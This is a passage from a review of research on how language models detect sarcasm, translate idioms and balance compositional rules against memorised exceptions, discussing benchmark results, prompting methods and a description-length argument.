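They then calculated how often a randomly chosen sarcastic pair scored higher than a randomly chosen mismatched one. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figure was 90%, although the model gave the right answer to both captions for only 13% of images. It scored the two kinds of caption quite differently, but almost all the scores were on the "no" side of its threshold. InternVL2.5-8B ranked the pairs correctly only 67% of the time, so moving its threshold would help much less.

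Even Qwen's 90% score doesn't prove that it recognised the sarcasm. The sarcastic captions came from social media and language models wrote the others, so a caption's style largely reveals whether it is sarcastic. A BERT classifier trained on the captions without the images was right 99.6% of the time.

The models had no such training, but three of the first four got more sarcastic–mismatched pairs right without the image than with it. LLaVA, for instance, rose from 51% to 72%. The question also changed from whether the caption was sarcastic "with respect to the image" to whether the text was sarcastic, which may have made the models more likely to answer "yes". Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 74% to 54% without the image, so it was evidently using the image.

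To test for shortcuts directly, the researchers inserted misleading cues into the mismatched captions, including explicit words such as "ironic", hashtags, and claims about text that wasn't in the image. A claim about absent text cut LLaVA's accuracy on mismatched captions from 86% to 9%. Explicit words had the largest effect on Qwen3-VL-32B, cutting its accuracy from 86% to 24%, while features of social media style, such as hashtags, barely affected it.

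The strongest model did nearly as well as people on the original test, but it gave much more weight than they did to explicit words such as "ironic". Such words can reasonably suggest irony, but three annotators checked a sample of the edited captions and judged that the words left the correct answer unchanged in 96% of cases.

### Types of sarcasm and varieties of English

A reader can recognise that a remark is sarcastic without knowing why the speaker is using sarcasm. *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could distinguish seven types of sarcasm in 690 lines of television dialogue: self-deprecating, brooding, deadpan, polite, obnoxious, raging and manic. The paper's example of obnoxious sarcasm is "Nice driving! Did you get your license in a cereal box?", while an insincere compliment on an "interesting" outfit is polite sarcasm.

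Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved the highest accuracy, 57%, with a step-by-step prompt. About half the lines weren't sarcastic, so a model that always answered "not sarcastic" would have scored around 50%. The table gives Claude's accuracy by type under two prompts, with the agreement of an additional human annotator for comparison. Under the emotion prompt, the model has to compare the emotion of the remark with that of the situation.

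| Type | Step by step | Emotion prompt | Human annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | 6% | 9% | 39% |
| Deadpan | 33% | 50% | 55% |
| Polite | 10% | 33% | 57% |
| Manic | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Obnoxious | 25% | 39% | 67% |
| Raging | 25% | 42% | 71% |
| Self-deprecating | 26% | 35% | 87% |
| Not sarcastic | 91% | 66% | 95% |

The emotion prompt made Claude better at recognising most types of sarcasm but worse at recognising sincere lines, and its overall accuracy fell to 52%. Some of the difficulty comes from overlap between the categories. "Brooding" means frustration masked by politeness, which is hard to separate from "polite", and even the human annotator matched the brooding labels only 39% of the time. Deadpan sarcasm depends on a flat tone of voice, which a transcript doesn't record. But missing tone can't easily explain why Claude reached at most 35% on self-deprecation when the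 human annotator reached 87%.

All five models also mistook a sincere insult for sarcasm. One character catches another in a lie, asks whether someone took a walk down "Liars' Lane", and calls him a big liar. The joke is playful and exaggerated, but the speaker means the accusation. As with the mismatched captions, the models seem to have treated something that often accompanies sarcasm as sarcasm.

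Results can also depend on the variety of English. Srirag and colleagues trained nine models to detect sarcasm in Reddit comments, using separate training data for each variety. The F-scores below are averages over the nine models and give equal weight to both possible answers.

| | Australian | British | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Positive or negative | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
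| Share of comments that are sarcastic | 42% | 22% | 13% |

The researchers emphasise that models did worst on Indian English. For sarcasm, though, scores were higher for varieties with a larger share of sarcastic comments, and the Australian training data contained over three times as many sarcastic examples as the Indian data. The Indian comments also included more text that mixed English with other languages. A fairer comparison would use the same number of sarcastic and sincere comments for each variety.

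Larger models had no clear advantage. Multilingual BERT, a small, old model, tied for first with a Mistral model at an average of 0.68. Gemma 2 27B came last with 0.45, close to the score of about 0.42 that a model would have got by never answering "sarcastic".

### The dispute over step-by-step reasoning

In *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggested that a model might detect sarcasm better by taking in many cues together, in no fixed order, as they think people do, than by reasoning step by step. Philosophers who follow Grice, by contrast, describe irony as something a hearer works out, which suggests that reasoning should help. The study compared several prompts on four datasets of online debates, tweets and television dialogue.

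The "chain of contradiction" method asks the model for the surface sentiment, then the true intention, and then whether the two match. The "graph of cues" lets the model choose which cue to examine next, such as punctuation, topic or emotional words. Both are forms of step-by-step reasoning, unlike the "bag of cues", which has the model judge the text several times using random selections of cues and takes a majority vote.

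The table gives average F1 scores out of 100. The last row comes from *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (Inoshita and Mizuno, 2025), which used the same prompts on a newer model and three of the four datasets.

| Model | Plain question | General step-by-step | Chain of contradiction | Graph of cues | Bag of cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68 | 56 | 71 | 67 | 67 |
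| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73 | 73 | 75 | 73 | 70 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45 | 45 | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 43 | 42 | 41 | 44 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 73 | – | 71 | 70 | 72 |

Yao and colleagues concede that the results for the two large models don't settle the question. They see stronger support for their view in the small models, where a fourth method, the "tensor of cues", raised the scores to 65 for Llama and 68 for Qwen. It combines vectors for three kinds of cue and feeds the result to the model. But unlike the other prompts, this method also trains on labelled examples of sarcasm, so the order of reasoning may not explain any of the improvement. Without training, the bag of cues clearly beat the graph of cues on Llama but not on Qwen.

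For GPT-4.1-mini, the plain question worked better than any of these prompts. Inoshita and Mizuno nevertheless argue for reasoning, provided that separate steps handle the parts. In their system, one copy of the model rates how positive the words are, from −1 to 1. A second copy imagines a likely situation for the remark, and a third rates how positively people would normally view that situation. The system then subtracts:

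D = M − E

M is the rating of the words, E is the rating of the situation, and D is the difference between them. If "Great job, you broke it again" gets 0.8 for its words and −0.7 for the broken machine, D is 1.5, a large mismatch. Because a lie or an exaggeration could also produce a large D, another copy of the model rates how likely the speaker is to intend sarcasm. A small classifier then combines the numbers.

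This system reached an average accuracy of 75.0%, compared with 73.1% for the plain question. On the smallest dataset, with about 200 test comments, the gain is four comments. The classifier was also trained on labelled examples and had a threshold tuned for each dataset, whereas the plain question involved no such training or tuning. The system generates the situation from the remark alone, so it can't make up for missing context.

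In Gao and colleagues' test on television dialogue, the step-by-step prompt raised the accuracy of all five models by 5 to 16 percentage points. But for three of the five, including Claude, it lowered the F1 score averaged over the categories, which gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. Much of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from the large "not sarcastic" category.

Reasoning did more harm in Mukhametsharip and colleagues' test with images. Their prompt asks the model to describe the image and the caption, explain what they mean together, state the author's intended message, and then decide. The prompt raised the four main models' accuracy on sarcastic captions but lowered their accuracy on mismatched ones. Qwen3-VL-32B changed most, going from 87% to 90% on sarcastic captions and from 86% to 14% on mismatched ones.

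The wording of the prompt may be partly responsible. A caption that belongs to another picture has no intended message about this one, but the prompt makes the model state one before it answers. Sarcasm is an obvious explanation once the model has invented a reason for the mismatch. Yao and colleagues also found that their three untrained methods mistook sincere texts for sarcasm more often than the reverse.

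Gemini 2.5 was the only model in these reasoning experiments with special training in reasoning. Such training helped models with idioms more than telling them to think step by step did, so newer reasoning models might benefit from reasoning about sarcasm where these models didn't.

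## Learning rules and exceptions together

A language model has to learn both the general rules for combining word meanings and the exceptions from the same text, which doesn't mark which phrases are exceptions. A model that always built meanings from individual words would interpret "kick the bucket" as striking a pail, while one that stored every phrase whole would get the idiom right but couldn't interpret "kick the lantern" without having seen it before.

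### Tests without idioms

In *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, an artificial language designed to test whether models learn the rules. The model learns to turn commands into actions, so that "jump twice and walk right" becomes two jumps, a right turn and a walk. In one test, "jump" appears in training only by itself. The training data includes "walk twice" and "run twice", and the model then has to carry out "jump twice". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the first networks tested were almost perfect on a random selection of commands but did very poorly on this test and on commands that needed longer sequences of actions.

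COGS, a 2020 successor, tests whether models can convert simple English sentences into their logical form. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) recounts that Transformers got 96 to 99% right when the test sentences resembled the training data, but only 16 to 35% when the sentences combined familiar parts in new ways. Single words in new positions were fairly easy for the models, but whole structures in new positions were hard. For example, a model that had seen phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects had to interpret one as the subject of "The pizza in the oven burned".

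Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, attribute poor generalisation to the data rather than the transformer. COGS has many different nouns but few different ways to build a noun phrase, so a model gets much more practice at swapping words than structures. When the researchers varied the diversity of both, greater diversity was associated with better generalisation to the same extent for words and structures. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) reports a result consistent with this explanation. Models that saw fewer distinct SCAN commands did worse on new combinations, even though the total number of training examples stayed at 100,000.

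Special methods have since come close to solving both tests. One system reached 99.6% on SCAN after training on randomly generated grammars, although ordinary transformers trained on SCAN itself still failed on longer commands and new sentence patterns (*A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025)). *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) argues, however, that most of the successful methods need either extra training data or architectures that nobody has shown to work beyond these tests.

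The well-known failures occur in small models trained only on one narrow dataset. Moisio and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which models with ordinary pretraining had no trouble with the structures that small models get wrong. But a pretrained model has already read many sentences like the one about the pizza, so its success does not show that it can generalise to a new structure.

SCAN does not test how a learner handles conflicts between rules and exceptions. "Walk twice" means the same thing in every command, so a learner that always composes can get a perfect score but would fail on "kick the bucket". If "walk twice" meant "sit down" instead, a learner would have to store that phrase and still apply the rule to "jump twice" and "walk thrice". Researchers can add such exceptions, but they have to decide how many to add and how often each occurs, whereas usage determines both in a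 natural language.

### Translating idioms word by word

Translation is a more natural test, because a word-by-word translation usually shows that a model has missed the idiom. In *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022) used seven small transformers to translate about 37,000 sentences into Dutch, German, Swedish, Danish, French, Italian and Spanish. The sentences contained 1,482 English idioms and came from MAGPIE, the collection of literal and figurative uses that DICE was meant to improve on.

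The researchers automatically labelled a translation as word for word if it contained the literal equivalent of one of the idiom's keywords, usually a noun, and as a paraphrase otherwise. The models distinguished figurative from literal uses, but not nearly enough. Depending on the language, they translated 76 to 82% of figurative uses word for word, compared with 91 to 95% of literal uses.

The share of figurative uses translated word for word overstates the errors somewhat, because some idioms keep their meaning when translated literally. For example, the study gives "Lo tendré en mente" as a word-for-word translation of "I'll bear it in mind", but it is good Spanish. The labels also don't record whether a paraphrase is correct.

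A translation transformer has two parts. The encoder processes the English sentence, and the decoder produces the translation while attending to the encoder's hidden states. Dankers, Lucas and Titov compared figurative uses that the models paraphrased with literal uses that they translated word for word. The attention patterns differed in several ways:

- The idiom's words attended more to each other.
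- They attended less to the rest of the sentence.
- While producing the paraphrase, the decoder attended less to the idiom's noun and more to the marker at the end of the English sentence, which carries little information.

The encoder therefore seems to group the idiom into a unit, and the decoder then relies less on the English words. Surprisingly, the idiom's words attend less to their context, though the context should help to decide whether "at sea" describes a sailor or a confused student. Perhaps most idioms in the collection are recognisable without it. A classifier could identify figurative uses better than chance from the input embeddings, before any attention had taken place.

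To test whether the hidden states cause the paraphrases, the researchers trained classifiers to predict from an idiom's hidden states whether the model would paraphrase it. They then removed the information the classifiers had used and ran the model again. The Dutch translation of "we don't see eye to eye" changed from "we don't agree" to roughly "we see no eye against eye". On average, 27% (Swedish) to 40% (Spanish) of an idiom's paraphrases became word-for-word translations.

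They interpret this as evidence of a causal link between the attention patterns and the paraphrases. But removing information about how common the idiom's words are had nearly the same effect, at 27 to 34%. The experiment shows that idiomatic translations are fragile, but it is weak evidence that the models depend on a specific signal for figurative meaning.

### Larger models and the scores they get

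Large language models translate idioms much better than these systems did, but not perfectly. In *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation*, Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025) annotated 900 translations by nine systems and found errors in 28% of those by GPT-4, the best system. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the figure is weak evidence about current models. The errors included partial and missing translations as well as literal ones.

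Measuring progress since then is difficult because the usual automatic scores are unreliable for idioms. Yang and colleagues found that all existing measures had correlations with human ratings below 0.48. *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) tested programs that estimate translation quality and found that most, especially older and smaller ones, scored literal translations of idioms higher than idiomatic ones.

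This makes it harder to interpret GPT-5.1's lower scores for verbal idioms in Liu, Ghosh and Jiang's test. If their automatic scorer had the same bias, part of the gap could come from good idiom translations being marked down. Human ratings of the same translations would show whether this happened.

Further training on translation doesn't seem to make large models more literal. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) followed LLaMA-65b, a 2023 model, while it trained on high-quality translations. The model's scores on two idiom measures stayed level or improved. One checks for forbidden literal translations, much like the keyword method.

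### Over-regularising and then memorising

Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021), in *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, examined how word-for-word translations of idioms arise during training. They trained English–Dutch transformers on about 1 million, 9 million or 69 million sentence pairs and tested them at ten stages. They used 20 idioms that each occur at least 200 times in the full data and are rarely translated literally by Dutch translators. "By heart", for example, is "uit het hoofd" ("from the head") in Dutch, so a translation containing "hart" ("heart") counted as too literal.

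All the models went through three phases. At first they produced almost only common Dutch words, so the literal keyword was absent only because they couldn't translate yet. Then word-for-word translations peaked, and after that the models gradually memorised the idioms. In real sentences, with the full training data, the peak was 95% for "out of the blue" and 90% for "by heart", but only 19% for "in the short run" and 11% for "come to terms with".

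Fully trained models made fewer of these errors if their training sets were larger. When the researchers put random words around the idioms, the model translated nearly every idiom literally, including "out of the blue". It had learned the idiomatic translation but used it only in suitable sentences.

The same models were often not compositional enough with ordinary language. The researchers joined two unrelated sentences with "and", then changed one noun in the first. With sentences from real text, the model trained on the most data left its translation of the second sentence unchanged only 72% of the time. When a word was replaced with a synonym or alternative spelling, such as "doughnut" with "donut", the rest of the translation stayed the same 63% of the time, and the errors included translating the snack as a donkey.

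In the first of these tests, 38% of the inconsistencies the researchers examined were harmless differences in wording, while 40% involved an error in one of the translations. Nothing in the sentences called for any of these changes. The models could build a phrase's meaning from its parts and could also treat a phrase as a whole, but they didn't reliably use each approach where it was appropriate.

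More data improved both abilities. The 72% figure was only 58% for models trained on 1 million sentence pairs. As the models learned more idioms, they also handled ordinary sentences more consistently, so learning exceptions need not come at the expense of the rule. Hashimoto and Tsuruoka had expected a learner with nearly unlimited data to rely entirely on stored phrases.

### Can one network do both?

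Children learning English go through a similar stage. They may say "went" at first, then "goed", and later "went" again. Since the 1980s, researchers have debated whether this requires one mechanism for rules and another for stored exceptions, or whether a single network could produce the whole pattern.

*The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (Sabatelli, 2026) reproduced this pattern without any language. A small network learned a smooth curve in which one stretch, which supplied about 15% of the training examples, sat 0.8 higher than the general rule predicted. The network first raised its predictions there by about 0.65. That increase shrank to 0.43 as the network learned the rest of the curve better, partly replacing the exception with the rule, and then grew toward the correct 0.8.

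The relapse was worst when exceptions were rare. With 2.5% of the examples in the exceptional stretch, the predictions fell by about 0.5 before recovering, while at 40% they hardly fell. Rarity doesn't fully explain the relapse, because one of the four curves Sabatelli tried produced almost no relapse. The translation models differ from both the children and this network, since they showed no early phase of translating idioms correctly.

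In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) ask when a learner can know both a rule and its exceptions after training. In their model, a rule assigns most examples to one of two classes, and a coin toss decides the class of the rest. The learner isn't told which examples follow the rule. It has to memorise the randomly assigned examples and apply the rule to new ones.

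A learner that only takes a weighted sum of its inputs can't learn both a rule and random exceptions to it well. The weights that capture the rule give the wrong answer for about half of the random examples, and changing them to fit those examples damages the rule. A learner with many more parameters than it needs for the rule can use the spare ones for the exceptions. When a tenth of the examples were random, one such learner memorised nearly all of the random ones and still did well on new examples.

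This is a good reason to doubt that rules and exceptions need separate mechanisms. But random labels are only a rough approximation of idioms, which often have some internal structure, as "pull strings" and "she typed her fingers off" do.

### Rules or similar examples?

A model that seems to follow a rule may be doing something else. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, investigated how models turn adjectives into nouns. The noun ending is regular for some adjectives, as in "available" and "availability" or "selfish" and "selfishness", but adjectives ending in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either "-ity" or "-ness".

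The researchers compared GPT-J, a 2021 language model with public training data, with two simpler programs that learned from the same text. One derives general rules from the words in the text. The other stores the words and chooses the ending that the most similar ones take. All three chose endings for 200 invented adjectives. The table shows how often the better version of each simpler program agreed with GPT-J.

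| Adjectives ending in | Example | Rule program | Analogy program |
|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 89% | 89% |
| -ish | friquish | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | cormasive | 66% | 69% |
| -ous | momogorous | 66% | 70% |

The two programs make identical predictions for regular adjectives but differ on words such as "pepulative". The rules favour "pepulativity", because most words ending in "-tive" take "-ity". But "pepulative" resembles "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training data, against 26 for "manipulativity". The analogy program therefore predicts "-ness", and so does GPT-J.

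The advantage for analogy is small, and for "-ive" it isn't statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues also argue from word frequency. If a model produces "selfishness" by rule, it doesn't need to store the word, so it should be equally confident about common and rare nouns of this kind. GPT-J was more confident about the common ones in every class, including the most regular. The researchers conclude that it doesn't handle any of the classes by rule, and that what looks like a rule is one end of a scale of regularity.

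The frequency effect is good evidence that GPT-J stores regular words. It is weaker evidence that GPT-J has no rule, because a model could store "selfishness" and also apply a rule to "friquish". Goldberg's account of phrasal verbs allows for this overlap. The results do count against the view that a model stores only exceptions and produces every regular word by rule.

Idioms are also a problem for analogy, because a model that extends meanings to similar phrases has to learn that "kick the pail" does not mean "die", even though "kick the bucket" does.

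People also seem to use stored examples differently: they tend to count how many different words follow a pattern, whereas GPT-J is influenced by how often each word occurs. Twenty-two English speakers chose endings for the same invented adjectives. GPT-4 agreed with their majority choice on 44% of the "-ive" words and 40% of the "-ous" words, less than the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-J agreed on 63% and 50%, so the larger model was less like people on this task.

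### The cheapest description

How much a learner should store depends partly on how compactly the language can be described. Elmoznino and colleagues score a language by comparing the complexity of its meanings with the complexity of the function that produces them. They describe two extremes for this function, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words and sentences of three words. A lookup table for whole sentences needs a billion entries. If each word contributes its own part of the meaning, the table needs only 1,000 entries, plus a short rule for joining the parts.

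They also applied the score to English photo captions and to machine translations of them into four other languages. All five languages scored as about equally compositional. But this result provides little evidence about idioms, because captions mostly describe what is in the picture.

A language with a few idioms lies between the two extremes. Suppose a language has 20 verbs and 50 nouns, which combine into 1,000 phrases such as "kick the bucket". Each word's meaning takes 10 bits to write down, and each phrase's meaning takes 20 bits because it has two such parts. The rule for combining a verb with a noun takes 100 bits, so the words and the rule together take 70 × 10 + 100 = 800 bits.

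Ten of the phrases are idioms, so the rule gives them the wrong meaning, and an exact description has to correct it. One way is to mark every phrase as "regular" or "irregular" with one bit and add the 20-bit meaning of each irregular one. Another is to list only the ten idioms with their meanings. Picking out one phrase in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so each entry takes about 30 bits, including the meaning.

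| Description | Words and rule | Stored phrases or corrections | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of all phrases | 0 | 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Rule, with a mark on every phrase | 800 | 1,000 + 10 × 20 = 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Rule and list of exceptions | 800 | 10 × 30 = 300 | 1,100 |

The rule with a short list of exceptions takes the fewest bits. It takes fewer bits than listing every phrase until 640 of the 1,000 phrases are irregular. It also handles new words more efficiently, since adding a noun to the rule's vocabulary takes 10 bits and gives the meanings of 20 new phrases, which would take 400 bits to list.

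Idioms that share a pattern can move from the list to a rule. If five of the ten idioms follow a pattern, like "cried her eyes out" and "laughed her head off", a second rule of 60 bits could replace their 150 bits of list. With only two such phrases, it would save nothing. The shortest description of a real language would therefore contain rules of very different scope, some covering only a handful of phrases. This is closer to Hofmann and colleagues' scale of regularity than to a sharp division between rules and exceptions. It doesn't show that models find the shortest description, and GPT-J evidently stores more than it needs to.

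### Why sarcasm doesn't fit on the list

An entry on the list, like a stored vector, gives a phrase only one meaning, so a sarcastic "great job" gets the same meaning as a sincere one. Similarly, the learners in Farné and colleagues' model can memorise any label for an example, however arbitrary, but can't give the same example two labels.

One could instead record for each remark whether the speaker is being sarcastic. Suppose 5% of remarks are, and nothing else is known about them. The cost per remark is then

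−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits

This comes to about 2,900 bits for 10,000 remarks and about 29,000 bits for 100,000. The list of idioms takes 300 bits regardless of the number of remarks.

A hearer also needs extra information each time someone uses an idiom that has a literal reading, such as "kick the bucket", to tell which meaning is intended. But this applies only to the ten phrases on the list, and the hearer is choosing between two known meanings. Any of the 1,000 phrases could be sarcastic, and the 2,900 bits don't include what the speaker meant instead.

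Sarcasm is easier to interpret if the hearer knows something about the situation, such as that the printer is jammed. But a learner can't store that information as part of the meaning of "great job".
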